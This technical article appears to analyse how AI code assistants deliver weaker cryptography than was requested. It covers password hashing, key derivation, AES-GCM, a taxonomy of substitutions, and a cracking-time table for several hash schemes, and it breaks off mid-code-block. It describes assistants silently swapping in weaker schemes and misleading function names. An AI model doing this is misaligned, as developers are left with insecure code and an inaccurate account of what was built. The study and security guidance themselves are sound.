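# Weaker cryptography in AI-generated code than the design asked for

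## The cryptography a secure design specifies

Weakened cryptography in AI-generated code is a software fault that occurs when a developer asks a code assistant (an AI system that writes programs from requests in ordinary language) for one cryptographic scheme and receives a weaker one. For example, the developer may ask for a deliberately slow function for storing passwords and receive a fast general-purpose one, or ask for encryption that detects tampering and receive encryption that only hides the text. The program can still work normally in daily use, with users logging in and their data decrypting correctly.

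Judging the code requires knowing what the design specified and why. The running example is a web service that stores private notes for its users. It needs a way to check passwords, a source of secret keys, and encryption for every note it writes to its database. The assumed attacker has copied the database, and may even be able to write to it, but does not have the service's master key.

### Hashes, keys and ciphers

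A *hash function* turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, and the same input always gives the same output. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. Someone who knows a cryptographic hash should not be able to easily find the input behind it, or a different input with the same hash, according to *Use of an inappropriate cryptographic hashing algorithm on passwords*, the documentation for a rule in GitHub's code scanner CodeQL.

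Passwords need more than that, because people choose them from a range small enough to search. An attacker who has a password's hash can hash one guess after another until the outputs match, and a faster hash function makes this search faster. SHA-256 is a *fast hash*, a general-purpose function designed to be quick to compute. CodeQL classes SHA-3 and the whole SHA-2 family, including SHA-256, as weak against this kind of offline guessing.

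A *password hash* is a deliberately slow or memory-intensive function for storing passwords, such as Argon2id, scrypt or bcrypt. Its *work factor* sets how much time or memory each run takes. The service runs the function once per login, while an attacker has to run it for every guess. A *salt* is a random value that the service feeds into the function with the password and stores beside the result. Two users with the same password then have different records, so an attacker has to guess each one's password separately.

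A *key* is the secret value that controls a cryptographic operation, and a *key derivation function* (KDF) turns a secret into one or more keys. If the secret is a password, the KDF needs a work factor to slow down guessing, but a fast KDF is fine for a long random value, which nobody can guess at any speed.

A *message authentication code* (MAC) is a short value computed from a message and a key. Anyone with the key can check whether the message was altered by recomputing the code and comparing, because nobody can produce a valid code for an altered message without the key. HMAC is a standard way to build a MAC from a hash function.

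A *cipher* uses a key to turn readable data (plaintext) into unreadable data (ciphertext) and back. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is a block cipher that transforms exactly 128 bits at a time. Messages vary in length, so a program also needs a *mode of operation*, the procedure that applies the cipher to a whole message. Many modes take a *nonce*, a value that the program must never reuse with the same key.

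Some encryption modes only hide the plaintext. *Authenticated encryption* (AEAD) also rejects altered ciphertext. It can protect *associated data*, which stays readable but which nobody can change without detection.

### What a specification fixes

A complete cryptographic specification includes the algorithm, its parameters, and how the parts are combined, because security depends on all three. "Encrypt the notes with AES" is incomplete because it specifies only the algorithm.

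The algorithm determines which protections are available. A single call to SHA-256 has no work factor to raise, and an encryption mode that produces no authentication tag does not by itself let the program detect an altered note.

How much protection Argon2id gives depends on its parameters. *Argon2 Memory-Hard Function for Password Hashing and Proof-of-Work Applications* (RFC 9106; Biryukov, Dinu and colleagues, 2021) permits a single pass over 32 KiB of memory with four lanes. The notes service uses three passes over 64 MiB, so each password guess takes 2,048 times the memory and requires computing 6,144 times as many memory blocks. A developer could truthfully describe either configuration as Argon2id.

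How the functions are joined is the easiest part to overlook, because each function may be correct on its own. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), the US standard for the encryption mode used here, states that security depends on meeting an algorithm's conditions as well as carrying out its steps. Its main example is the nonce. A program can call the right function with a nonce of the right length and still lose most of its protection by using the same nonce twice. Dworkin considers avoiding this almost as important as keeping the key secret.

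### The notes service

The service stores login records with Argon2id, set to 64 MiB of memory, 3 passes, 4 lanes and a 128-bit random salt. It derives separate keys from a random master key with HKDF-SHA-256. It encrypts each note with AES-256-GCM under a fresh 96-bit nonce, with the note's identifier as associated data.

| Choice | What it defends against |
|---|---|
| Argon2id at 64 MiB, 3 passes, 4 lanes | Rapid password guessing by someone with a stolen database |
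| 128-bit random salt for each password | One computation that tests a guess against every account |
| HKDF-SHA-256 with a different label for each key | Damage that spreads from one use of a key to another |
| AES with a 256-bit key | A search through all possible keys |
| GCM as the mode | Undetected changes to an encrypted note |
| Fresh 96-bit nonce for each encryption | Exposure of notes that share a nonce, and forged notes afterwards |
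| Note identifier as associated data | Moving one note's ciphertext into another note's place |

#### Login records

Argon2id makes password guessing harder by requiring memory for each guess. It first hashes the password, the salt and all the settings into a 64-byte starting value. It uses this value to fill memory with 1,024-byte blocks, computing each new block from the previous one and another elsewhere in memory. A 64 MiB setting gives 65,536 blocks, divided into four lanes of 16,384 that separate processor cores can fill in parallel. The second and third passes go over the same memory and mix new values into the old ones. Finally, the function combines the last block of every lane and hashes the result to produce the value kept in the stored record.

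An attacker might try to save memory by discarding blocks and recomputing them on demand. Biryukov and colleagues measure the gain as the reduction in the product of chip area and time. The best attack they report reduces that product by a factor of 1.33 for Argon2id with several passes, and by about 2.1 for a single pass. The "id" refers to a compromise in how the function picks the earlier blocks. For the first half of the first pass, the choice does not depend on the password, which protects against an observer who can time memory accesses on the same machine. After that, the choice depends on the password, which makes the memory-saving shortcuts less effective.

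The design's settings, including its 256-bit output, match the second of two options recommended in RFC 9106. The first option is stronger and uses 2 GiB of memory and one pass. Biryukov and colleagues suggest it as the default for all environments, and the second option, which uses 64 MiB, for those short of memory. A login server can reasonably count as short of memory, since a hundred simultaneous logins would occupy 200 GiB under the first option and 6.25 GiB under the second. *Choosing Parameters*, in the documentation of the Python library argon2-cffi, offers both options as ready-made profiles, so a developer does not have to type the numbers by hand.

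That documentation calls RFC 9106 an official Internet standard, but the RFC is an Informational document from a research group of the Internet Research Task Force and is not on the standards track. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has its own recommendation for deriving keys from passwords. NIST (2023) decided to revise it to approve an additional memory-hard function, which the announcement does not name, and to give further guidance on the older PBKDF2. This is no reason to doubt the design's parameters, but a developer who must follow NIST's approved list should check whether Argon2id is on it before choosing that function.

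#### Keys

The master key is 256 random bits, and the service never encrypts anything with it directly. Krawczyk and Eronen (2010), in *HMAC-based Extract-and-Expand Key Derivation Function (HKDF)*, or RFC 5869, define the function that turns it into working keys. HKDF has two steps. The first, extract, condenses the input secret into a uniform key. The second, expand, produces as much output as the program needs. SHA-256 already gives 32 bytes, so a 32-byte key takes one HMAC call in each step:

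```
prk = HMAC-SHA-256(salt, master_key)
key = HMAC-SHA-256(prk, info || 0x01)
```

The double bar joins two strings end to end. The security of the joining depends on `info`, a label that ties the key to its purpose. The notes service uses one label for the key that encrypts notes and another for the key that authenticates the tokens that keep users logged in. Different labels give keys that are unrelated for practical purposes, so learning the token key doesn't help anyone read a note. Using separate keys also meets Dworkin's requirement, in the encryption standard, that a key for GCM serve no other purpose.

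Because the master key is already random, RFC 5869 would let the service skip HKDF's extract step. It also allows applications to keep the step for compatibility, and the design keeps it. The design supplies no salt, so HKDF uses a string of zero bytes. The RFC encourages a salt wherever one is available, mainly because it strengthens extraction, but a uniformly random master key needs that least. A second program that reads the same notes would have to make exactly the same choices, since a different choice can give a different key.

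HKDF cannot stand in for Argon2id. Krawczyk and Eronen point out that its extract step can concentrate the unpredictability in a secret but cannot add to it, and that their specification, RFC 5869, has no mechanism for slowing down password guesses. Like RFC 9106, it is Informational, although it represents the consensus of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet protocols.

#### Notes

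GCM stands for Galois/Counter Mode. To encrypt a note, the program places a 32-bit counter after the 96-bit nonce to make a 128-bit block, encrypts that block with AES, raises the counter by one and repeats. It then combines the resulting stream with the note by bitwise exclusive-or to produce the ciphertext. This encryption alone hides the text but lets an attacker flip chosen bits of the note by flipping the same bits of the ciphertext. GCM therefore also computes a tag over the ciphertext and the associated data. On decryption, the program recomputes the tag and returns an error instead of the note if the two tags differ.

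The note's identifier has to stay readable because the database needs it to find the right row. The tag still authenticates the identifier, which is included as associated data. If someone with write access copies the ciphertext of note 17 into the row for note 42, the service computes the tag with the identifier 42, the tags don't match, and decryption fails.

Dworkin recommends 96-bit nonces for interoperability, efficiency and simplicity. He also requires that the chance of repeating a nonce under one key stay at or below 2⁻³². The service draws its nonces at random, and for random nonces the standard caps the number of encryptions at 2³² per key, about 4.3 billion. The chance of any repeat among *n* random 96-bit values is roughly *n*²/2⁹⁷, which for *n* = 2³² is 2⁻³³, within the required limit. Every edit of a note counts as an encryption, so a very busy service would have to switch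 to a new key before reaching the cap. HKDF can derive that key under a new label. Using a counter to make nonces can avoid the cap, but then the program must make sure that no counter value is reused after a power failure or on a second server.

The design uses the full 128-bit authentication tag. A random guess at a *t*-bit tag succeeds with probability 1/2ᵗ, but a skilled forger's odds against GCM are somewhat better and rise in proportion to the message's length, which is a reason to avoid short tags. *Världens viktigaste krypteringsalgoritm fyller 25 år*, a Swedish trade-press retrospective from etn.se, reports no practical attack on the AES algorithm itself since its publication in 2001. It also supports using a 256-bit key, because a quantum search could in theory reduce AES-256 to the strength AES-128 has against an ordinary search, which would still be adequate.

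The 2007 standard remains NIST's final text, but NIST is revising it. NIST (2024) decided to remove tags shorter than 96 bits, clarify the guidance on constructing nonces and confirm the construction in TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures web connections. In its latest step, the *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), NIST asks whether tags of 96 and 128 bits would be enough and whether any application needs variable-length nonces. It also proposes a second mode, wGCM, for a version of AES with 256-bit blocks. The call preceded any draft text and closed on July 31, 2026. The notes service uses a 96-bit nonce and a 128-bit tag, so it would need no change under any of these proposals.

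### The same service with weaker parts

Written as pseudocode, the design comes to a few lines:

```
# Login record
salt     = random_bytes(16)
record   = argon2id(password, salt, memory=64 MiB,
                    passes=3, lanes=4, length=32)

# Key for notes
note_key = hkdf_sha256(master_key, info="notes", length=32)

# One encrypted note
nonce    = random_bytes(12)
ciphertext, tag = aes_256_gcm(note_key, nonce, note,
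                              associated_data=note_id)
```

A developer who asked for this might receive the following instead:

```
# Login record
salt     = random_bytes(16)
record   = sha256(salt + password)

# Key for notes
note_key = sha256(master_key)

# One encrypted note
iv         = random_bytes(16)
ciphertext = aes_256_cbc(note_key, iv, pad(note))
```

The second version is weaker than the design, even though it uses a random salt, a modern hash and a 256-bit AES key, and its login record and note key are both 32 bytes, as specified. The salt still gives users with the same password different records, but the work factor is gone, so an attacker can test each guess with a single fast hash instead of three passes over 64 MiB. The note key is a bare hash of the master key. It is as hard to guess as the master key, but the hash includes no label, so deriving the token key the same way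 would return the note key again.

CBC, or cipher block chaining, is an older mode that combines each block of the note with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it. It hides the text but produces no tag, so the service can't reliably detect whether someone has altered a note. It also has no input for associated data, so the encryption no longer uses the note's identifier.

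## What counts as a weaker substitution

The second version of the notes service departs from the design in its login record, its note key and its encryption, and each departure helps an attacker. Other departures would be harmless. For example, a different authenticated cipher might protect the notes just as well. A *weaker substitution* is a departure that meets three conditions:

1. The request named a scheme.
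2. The code delivers a different algorithm, parameter or construction.
3. An attacker of the kind the designer had in mind now needs less effort.

### Applying the three conditions

A developer can specify a scheme without naming it in the prompt, by telling the assistant to follow a design document or an organisation's standard. For example, teams at the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) must follow its *Approved cryptographic standards*, which lists AES-256 for symmetric encryption, or ChaCha20 "where supported and appropriate". If a developer tells the assistant to follow this list, any scheme on it satisfies the request.

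Many requests specify some choices and leave others open, so the conditions apply to each choice separately. For example, "Encrypt the notes with AES-256" specifies the cipher and the key length but not the mode. Using AES-128 would be a substitution, but using a poor mode would not.

The second condition compares the code with the request, not with the best current advice. *Best practices for SASL password hashing and storage* (Whited, 2026) gives draft recommendations for SASL, a framework that mail and chat programs use to log people in. It sets a minimum of 2 GiB of memory and two passes for Argon2id, far more memory than the notes service's 64 MiB. Code that uses 64 MiB is still not a substitution, because the developer asked for that amount, though the designer may want to reconsider it. The draft's figures may also change, since the July 2026 version was still in its working group's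 last call for comments.

The third condition depends on what the attacker can do. For example, using AES-CBC without authentication matters mainly if the attacker can write to the database as well as read it, as in the notes service's threat model.

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Allowed Cryptography List* (2026), a review draft for certifying login devices, provides a scale for measuring "less effort." An algorithm has a security level of *n* bits if the best known attack takes, on average, at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ but fewer than 2ⁿ computations, assuming the attacker has no more than 2⁸⁰ bytes of storage. On this scale, AES-128 has a level of 128 and AES-256 a level of 256.

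Ordinary computers can't come close to trying every key at either length, so a drop from 256 to 128 bits matters only if the designer is worried about something else, such as a future quantum computer. The FIDO Alliance still recommends AES-128 and expects quantum search to give little or no advantage against it, but NÚKIB, the Czech national cyber agency, classes all ciphers with 128-bit or 192-bit keys as vulnerable to quantum computers and those with 256-bit keys as resistant. An AES-128 key in the notes service is a substitution either way, but it is weaker in practice only if the designer counts a quantum computer among the threats.

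The scale doesn't work for passwords. The FIDO list rates SHA-256 at 128 bits, but most passwords are far easier to guess than that. An attacker's effort is the number of likely guesses multiplied by the computation each guess takes.

### Disclosure

A substitution is *silent* if neither the code's comments nor the assistant's report discloses it. Disclosure is a separate condition because it makes no difference to the attacker, but it lets the developer accept the change, install a missing library or ask again.

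A comment can describe the code accurately and still not disclose the substitution. Someone who reads the comment "Hash the password with SHA-256" learns which function runs, but not that Argon2id was requested. A reader without the design would have no reason to object, so this substitution is still silent. A function called `hash_with_argon2` that runs SHA-256 is worse, because the name would mislead even a reader who knows the design.

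### Misuse, insecure defaults and backdoors

Code can be insecure in other ways that call for a different fix.

| Request | Code | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| AES-256-GCM | AES-256-CBC with no authentication | Weaker substitution |
| AES-256-GCM | AES-256-GCM with one nonce for every note | Misuse |
| "Encrypt the notes with AES" | AES in ECB mode | Insecure default |
| AES-256-GCM | AES-256-GCM, with a hidden copy of the key for an outsider | Backdoor |
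| AES-256-GCM | ChaCha20-Poly1305 | Departure without weakening |

*Misuse* means that the code contains the named scheme but breaks one of its conditions. The developer fixes it by correcting how the code calls the scheme. An *insecure default* fills a gap in the request, so the developer fixes it by making the request more complete. That may not help after a substitution, because the developer had already named the scheme.

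In *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024) scored the choice of a programming interface separately from its use. They gave 48 Java tasks to GPT-4 in 2023 and requested 30 answers to each. Among the valid programs for tasks on Java's built-in cryptography, nearly 99% used the right interface, but about 62% of those used it insecurely. The model is old, so these rates don't describe current assistants.

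In the study, four programs that should have derived a key from a password called Java's plain hashing interface instead. This resembles a substitution, although the tasks described a function to perform and did not necessarily name an algorithm. Most programs for the CBC tasks misused CBC by giving it a predictable initialization vector, the starting value that CBC needs to be unpredictable. Most programs for general symmetric encryption used ECB, a mode that turns equal blocks of plaintext into equal blocks of ciphertext. Java defaults to ECB when a program specifies no mode, and this insecure default caused part of the result.

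Some studies group these faults together. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for cryptographic flaws in generated Python code, defines "weak key derivation" to include a missing salt, too few iterations and a fast hash. That category is sensible for measuring how vulnerable code is, but a count of such flaws can't show how often an assistant replaced a scheme the developer had named.

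A *backdoor* differs from all of these in intent, because someone plants the weakness to exploit it or let another party do so. A backdoor can be a weaker substitution, but it can also keep the named scheme and leak the key. The definition of a weaker substitution leaves out intent because the code alone seldom reveals it and because intent doesn't change the effort an attack takes.

### Hard cases

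#### bcrypt in place of Argon2id

bcrypt is also a password hash, with a work factor called its cost, so this case is much closer than SHA-256. The answer depends partly on the settings. *Minimum Password Settings*, a web page from December 2022, derives minimum settings from the speed of graphics cards. It gives cost 9 for bcrypt, and 19 MiB with two passes as one of its options for Argon2id.

The page's Argon2 formula divides a card's memory bandwidth by a target that appears to be 10,000 guesses per second. By the same formula, the notes service's 64 MiB and three passes would limit the card to about 1,700 guesses per second. Each step in bcrypt's cost factor doubles the work, so if cost 9 meets the same target, cost 12 would limit the card to about 1,250. So on a graphics card, bcrypt at cost 12 looks roughly as strong as the design, while cost 9 looks several times weaker.

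Attackers can use custom chips as well as graphics cards. bcrypt needs only about 4 KiB of memory per guess, so these chips can run many guesses in parallel. The designer chose Argon2id to make this expensive. Whited advises against bcrypt for new systems and recommends a cost factor of at least 12 for old ones.

bcrypt also limits the length of a password, to between 50 and 72 bytes depending on the implementation. Some implementations ignore everything after the limit, while NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a service to verify the entire password. This seldom helps an attacker, since the part that counts is already long. It can help if the program puts other data in front of the password and pushes most of the password past the limit.

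The verdict is that bcrypt is a weaker substitution here, but a mild one at cost 12 or above.

#### PBKDF2 in place of Argon2id

PBKDF2 slows password guessing by repeating a fast function many times, and it uses almost no memory. An organisation may still need it, because some contracts allow only cryptographic modules validated under FIPS 140, a US government standard. Whited recommends PBKDF2 for new password storage only in this situation, with at least 600,000 iterations.

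Using PBKDF2 to meet a requirement for validated modules is also a weaker substitution if the request named Argon2id. A good reason for the change doesn't make passwords any harder to guess. If the developer asked for both Argon2id and validated modules, and no validated module offers Argon2id, no code can satisfy the request, so the assistant should report the conflict. Once the developer agrees to PBKDF2, it is part of the design, and using it is no longer a substitution.

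A rule that allows only a language's built-in modules is a weaker reason for using PBKDF2. Where Argon2 is unavailable, Whited's draft recommends scrypt, which also requires a lot of memory and comes with some standard libraries. NIST's guidelines alone don't mandate PBKDF2 either, since they require a "suitable" password hashing scheme and only recommend an approved one.

#### ChaCha20-Poly1305 in place of AES-256-GCM

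This substitution is not weaker. ChaCha20-Poly1305 is authenticated encryption with a 256-bit key, a 96-bit nonce, a 128-bit tag and support for associated data. The note identifier still protects against moving ciphertext between rows, and the chance of repeating a random nonce is unchanged.

Replacing GCM with ChaCha20-Poly1305 changes some of the limits the service must respect. The Czech agency NÚKIB approves ChaCha20-Poly1305 for less than 256 GB of data per key. If notes average 4 KB, the service would reach this limit after about 64 million encryptions, long before GCM's cap of 4.3 billion. Code that kept the design's schedule for changing keys could therefore exceed NÚKIB's limit. The new code also couldn't decrypt notes the service had already stored with GCM.

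#### AES-CBC with HMAC in place of AES-256-GCM

Bare CBC is weaker, but CBC combined with a message authentication code can match GCM if the program joins them correctly. The program has to encrypt first and then compute the code over the ciphertext. The FIDO Alliance adds three conditions:

- The cipher and HMAC must use independent keys.
- HMAC must cover the initialization vector. Otherwise an attacker can alter the first block of a note by altering the vector.
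- If messages vary in length, HMAC must also cover the length, placed before any part that varies. Otherwise the same bytes might divide into fields in more than one way.

In the notes service, the HMAC must also cover the note identifier, and the program should check the HMAC before it decrypts anything.

A correct combination of AES-256-CBC with HMAC-SHA-256 is not a weaker substitution for AES-256-GCM, although the FIDO list appears to rate it lower, with a level of 128 compared with 256. The list gives a combination the lower of the cipher's and HMAC's levels, and it limits HMAC's level to half the bits in the hash function's internal state, or 128 for SHA-256. That 128 refers to forging a message, and GCM is no stronger against forgery. The same list rates GMAC, which is GCM's tag used on its own, no higher than the length of the tag, or 128 bits in this design. Reading a note still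 requires breaking AES-256 in both cases. Code that misses any of the joining conditions may well be a weaker substitution.

#### SHA-256 over a token and over a password

Suppose the design applies Argon2id to both passwords and the random 256-bit tokens that keep users logged in, and the code uses SHA-256 for both. The substitution is weaker only for the passwords, because the tokens are too random to guess even when the hash is fast.

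A fast hash is enough for the random token, and HKDF is enough for the master key, because nobody can guess either input. NIST applies this reasoning to recovery codes and similar one-time secrets. It lets a service store secrets of 112 bits or more with an ordinary approved hash, but requires a salted password hash for shorter ones. A six-digit code has only a million possible values, so SHA-256 would barely protect it.

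For passwords, SHA-256 is clearly a weaker substitution, and Whited prohibits it by name because it is designed for speed. A reviewer can't tell whether SHA-256 is a weaker substitution just by searching the code for `sha256`, because the answer depends on where the input came from.

#### Argon2id with a lower work factor

If the request specified 64 MiB and three passes and the code uses 19 MiB and two, the code is a weaker substitution, because the parameters were part of the named scheme. This is true even though the code's settings meet the minimum on the *Minimum Password Settings* page. Each password guess takes about 30% of the memory and a fifth of the block computations that it would take with the requested settings.

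If the request said only "Argon2id" and left the settings open, a low value would be an insecure default rather than a weaker substitution. If the request did specify the memory setting, raising it to 2 GiB without asking would be a substitution but not a weaker one, though it could still bring down the login server under heavy load.

#### A fast hash as a fallback

Generated code may contain the right scheme and a weak alternative for machines where the library is missing:

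```
try:
    record = argon2id(password, salt, ...)
except LibraryMissing:
    record = sha256(salt + password)
```

If the design asks for Argon2, code that falls back to SHA-256 when the Argon2 library is missing makes a weaker substitution on every machine without the library. The developer's own machine probably has it, so the fallback may first run in production. Any password hashes the fallback stores stay weak after someone installs the library, until the service hashes those passwords again. A code comment describing the fallback would disclose the substitution, but the people who run the server may never read it.

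The code should stop with an error instead. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, requires cryptographic modules to "fail securely". In CIPHER, Manolov and colleagues classify a related flaw as a protocol downgrade, in which a program accepts a weaker algorithm without enforcing a minimum.

### The dispute over equally strong replacements

Suppose an assistant silently uses ChaCha20-Poly1305 where the developer asked for AES-256-GCM. People disagree about whether this is a failure.

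One side judges the code by its security. The designer specified "AES-256-GCM" to stop an attacker from reading or altering notes, and the code still does that. Specialists often accept several schemes for the same job. Paragon Initiative Enterprises (2016), a security consultancy, reported that cryptographers disagreed about how to rank password hashes but accepted Argon2, bcrypt, scrypt and even PBKDF2. NÚKIB lists GCM, ChaCha20-Poly1305 and encrypt-then-MAC combinations as approved authenticated encryption. Counting every departure as a failure would also penalise improvements, such as an assistant using Argon2id when asked to store passwords with MD5. Reviewing harmless differences also leaves less time for dangerous ones.

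Manolov and colleagues checked CIPHER's automated judge, a language model that looks for vulnerabilities in code. The judge repeatedly flagged functions that also allowed SHA-384 and SHA-512 when the prompt had requested only SHA-256. The researchers counted these flags as false positives because the additional hash algorithms are not weaker.

The other side judges the code by whether it matches the request. Designers choose schemes for reasons unrelated to an attacker's effort. For example, another program may have to read the data, or an auditor may have approved a specific list of schemes. Even the additional hash functions in CIPHER could cause problems, because SHA-512 produces 64 bytes and another program may expect 32.

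The best example for this side is the FIDO Alliance's certification procedure, which determines a login device's overall strength by looking up the level of every algorithm the device uses. ChaCha20-Poly1305 is not on the list, and a vendor who wants to add an algorithm has to justify it in writing. The list doesn't bind the notes service, but it illustrates that someone has to establish that two schemes are equivalent for a particular use. Comparing CBC plus HMAC with GCM required several conditions and a close reading of two security levels. An assistant that swaps schemes without saying so leaves this work to a reviewer who doesn't know it is needed.

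The conformity side has the better argument about silent replacements. The assistant can disclose a replacement in one sentence, and a developer who isn't told may not find out until an audit fails or another program can't decrypt a database of notes. Once the assistant discloses the change, the security side's argument is much stronger, and the developer can decide whether compatibility or certification matters. But an equally strong replacement, even a silent one, should not be counted as weak cryptography. A study of how well assistants follow instructions should count it separately.

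## Plain hashes in place of password hashing and key derivation

An attacker who has copied the notes service's database can guess passwords offline, on their own hardware, where the service can't see or limit the attempts. The length of the search depends on two numbers:

time = candidate passwords / guesses per second

When generated code protects login records with a weaker scheme than the design asked for, an attacker can test password guesses faster. The number of guesses needed still depends largely on the password the user chose.

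### Guess rates on one graphics card

Password crackers commonly use hashcat, a program that runs guesses on graphics cards. *NVIDIA RTX 4090 Benchmark HC 7.0.0* (slyexe, 2025), a forum post, lists hashcat's speeds on a high-end gaming card. The card computed 22.1 billion SHA-256 hashes per second. It made 212,600 guesses per second against bcrypt at cost 5, and 80,188 against the master passwords of LastPass, a password manager that uses PBKDF2 with SHA-256, set to about 100,000 iterations in this test.

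That benchmark has no figure for Argon2id. Five days earlier, a separate hashcat 7.0.0 run on the same model of card reached about 1,700 guesses per second against Argon2id at 64 MiB and three passes. The run used one lane instead of the design's four, which doesn't change the memory or the number of blocks. The result agrees with the estimate from memory bandwidth in the previous section.

The RTX 5090 is newer, but its published figures are patchier. In the hashcat forum thread *GeForce RTX 5090*, contributors doubted that the first results came from a well-tuned setup. Specops' *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?* (2026), from a vendor of password-policy software, reports that the RTX 5090 is about 25% faster than the older card on SHA-256 and 43% faster on bcrypt, differences that hardly matter here.

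*Evaluating Argon2 Adoption and Effectiveness in Real-World Software* (2025) cites an earlier finding that an attacker needs 149,053,078 guesses on average to crack over half the passwords in three real-world datasets. The table applies each guess rate to a candidate list of that length, first for one account and then for a notes service with 100,000 accounts.

| Login record | Guesses per second | One account | 100,000 accounts |
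|---|---|---|---|
| MD5, no salt | 163 billion | 0.9 milliseconds | 0.9 milliseconds |
| SHA-256 with a salt | 22.1 billion | 7 milliseconds | 11 minutes |
| PBKDF2, 5,000 iterations | 1.6 million (scaled) | 93 seconds | 107 days |
| bcrypt, cost 5 | 212,600 | 12 minutes | 2.2 years |
| PBKDF2, about 100,000 iterations | 80,188 | 31 minutes | 5.9 years |
| PBKDF2, 600,000 iterations | 13,400 (scaled) | 3.1 hours | 35 years |
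| Argon2id, 19 MiB, 2 passes | 8,600 (scaled) | 4.8 hours | 55 years |
| bcrypt, cost 10 | 6,640 (scaled) | 6.2 hours | 71 years |
| Argon2id, 64 MiB, 3 passes | 1,700 | 24 hours | 278 years |
| bcrypt, cost 12 | 1,660 (scaled) | 25 hours | 284 years |

The scaled rates assume that PBKDF2 slows in proportion to its iterations, that each increase of 1 in bcrypt's cost setting halves the rate, and that Argon2id slows in proportion to the blocks it computes. The bcrypt assumption is fairly accurate in practice. In *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds*, maxdha (2025) reported about 9,900 guesses per second at cost 10, compared with the 9,200 predicted from the quoted speed of 294,000 at cost 5.

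The SHA-256 rate comes from a test without a salt. Adding one should change the speed very little, because a 16-byte salt and a typical password fit in a single 64-byte block, which SHA-256 processes at once. The shortest times are theoretical, because a list this long fills more than a gigabyte and reading it takes longer than 7 milliseconds. The times for 100,000 accounts are upper limits, since an attacker can stop working on an account after guessing its password.

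Specops' *Does Argon2 Mean Your Password is Uncrackable?* (2026) puts the cost of renting eight RTX 5090s at around $5 per hour, or about 63 cents per card. At that price, running the list against every account costs about 12 cents with salted SHA-256 and $1.5 million with the design's Argon2id settings.

Running it against one account protected by Argon2id costs about $15. The work factor makes mass cracking expensive, but it gives little protection to a person with a common password whose notes an attacker specifically wants. Some user populations have passwords that are even easier to guess. *Evaluating Argon2 Adoption* also cites Bonneau's calculation that half the passwords in several leaked datasets can be found within roughly 0.9 to 3.2 million guesses, which would take 9 to 31 minutes per account at the Argon2id rate.

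Argon2id helps most when the password is fairly good. A password of eight characters chosen at random from the 95 printable ones has 6.6 quadrillion possibilities. One RTX 4090 would need three and a half days to try them all against SHA-256 and about 124,000 years against the design's Argon2id. An article in Red Hat Research Quarterly simulated an attack on disk encryption that uses Argon2 and estimated that cracking an eight-character password could take thousands of machines and hundreds of millions of dollars over ten years.

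### The substitutions, from worst to mildest

#### Plaintext and reversible storage

```
record = password
record = base64_encode(password)
record = aes_encrypt(service_key, password)
```

With the first two lines, an attacker doesn't have to guess anything. Base64 encodes bytes as text, and anyone can reverse it because it uses no key.

The third line is harder to judge. Under the notes service's threat model, it hides the passwords from someone who has only the database for as long as `service_key` stays secret. But the code has lost one-wayness, so anyone who obtains the key can immediately turn every record back into its password, including passwords too strong to guess. Users who chose the same password elsewhere then lose those accounts too.

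A secret key can still add a layer of protection. NIST recommends that a service apply a keyed operation in addition to the password hash and store the key separately from the hashed passwords. An attacker who has only the database then can't test guesses. If the attacker also steals the key, each guess still requires computing the slow password hash.

#### Unsalted MD5 or SHA-1

```
record = md5(password)
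```

This code loses both the work factor and the salt. Without a salt, the record depends on the password alone, which allows two shortcuts.

The attacker can do the hashing before stealing anything. A sorted table of all 149 million candidates and their MD5 hashes takes roughly 4 GB, and the attacker can then find a password by looking up its hash. A *rainbow table* covers more candidates in less space by storing only the ends of long chains of hashes and recomputing the middle.

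The attacker can also hash each candidate password once and compare the result with all 100,000 records, which is why the table gives the same time for one account as for all of them. Users with the same password also have the same hash, so the attacker can see which passwords are popular before cracking any.

MD5 is a poor choice for storing passwords because it is fast. Reviewers often reject it for being "broken", meaning that researchers can construct two inputs with the same hash, but that attack doesn't help anyone recover a password. Replacing MD5 with SHA-256 slows the RTX 4090 by a factor of only 7.4, and SHA-1 falls between them at 58.6 billion hashes per second. Replacing SHA-256 with the design's Argon2id slows the card by a factor of 13 million.

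#### Salted SHA-256

```
salt   = random_bytes(16)
record = sha256(salt + password)
```

This is the login record in the weaker version of the notes service. A 16-byte random salt has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so the attacker can't prepare a table for all of them in advance. The attacker also has to hash each guess separately for each user, because a hash computed with one user's salt can't be checked against another user's record. *Detailed Performance*, which covers the password-cracking program Hash Suite, therefore gives hashes per second against salted records as candidates per second multiplied by the number of records.

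The salt therefore multiplies the work of attacking 100,000 accounts by 100,000, but it doesn't change the work of attacking one. The service stores the salt beside the hash because every login requires it, so the attacker has the salt too and still computes one SHA-256 hash per guess.

Some code uses a single salt for everyone, written into the program:

```
SALT   = "notes-app"
record = sha256(SALT + password)
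```

Ready-made tables of password hashes no longer work against this service, but an attacker who has read the code can build a new table that again covers every account.

Salted SHA-256 is also weaker than the password hashing Unix systems used half a century ago. Openwall's *Password Cracking* (2024) traces password hashing from a salted slow function on Unix in the late 1970s, through functions with adjustable slowness in the 1990s, to memory-hard functions in the 2010s. In slyexe's benchmark, the card tests 6 billion guesses per second against the old Unix scheme, which is based on the DES cipher, and about four times as many against salted SHA-256.

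#### PBKDF2 with too few iterations

```
record = pbkdf2_hmac_sha256(password, salt, iterations=1000)
```

PBKDF2 computes an HMAC of the salt, using the password as the key. It then repeatedly computes the HMAC of the previous result and combines all the results with exclusive-or. Each iteration needs the output of the one before, so an attacker has to carry out all of them for every guess.

The code keeps the salt but sets the work factor too low. At 1,000 iterations, one RTX 4090 can make about 8 million guesses per second and finish the list in 19 seconds. LastPass is a well-known case. HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 5090 Can Smoke An 8-Digit Password* suggests that attackers who breached the company may already have cracked some passwords because of a default of 5,000 iterations, which corresponds to 93 seconds in the table. LastPass had raised that default to 100,100 in 2018, before the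 2022 breach, but many older accounts had kept the lower setting.

If the developer asked for Argon2id, using PBKDF2 instead also removes the memory requirement. Raising the iterations can make up for this on a particular graphics card, but matching the design's settings on the RTX 4090 would take about 4.7 million iterations, which the server would also have to run at every login.

#### Argon2id with less memory

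```
record = argon2id(password, salt, memory=19 MiB,
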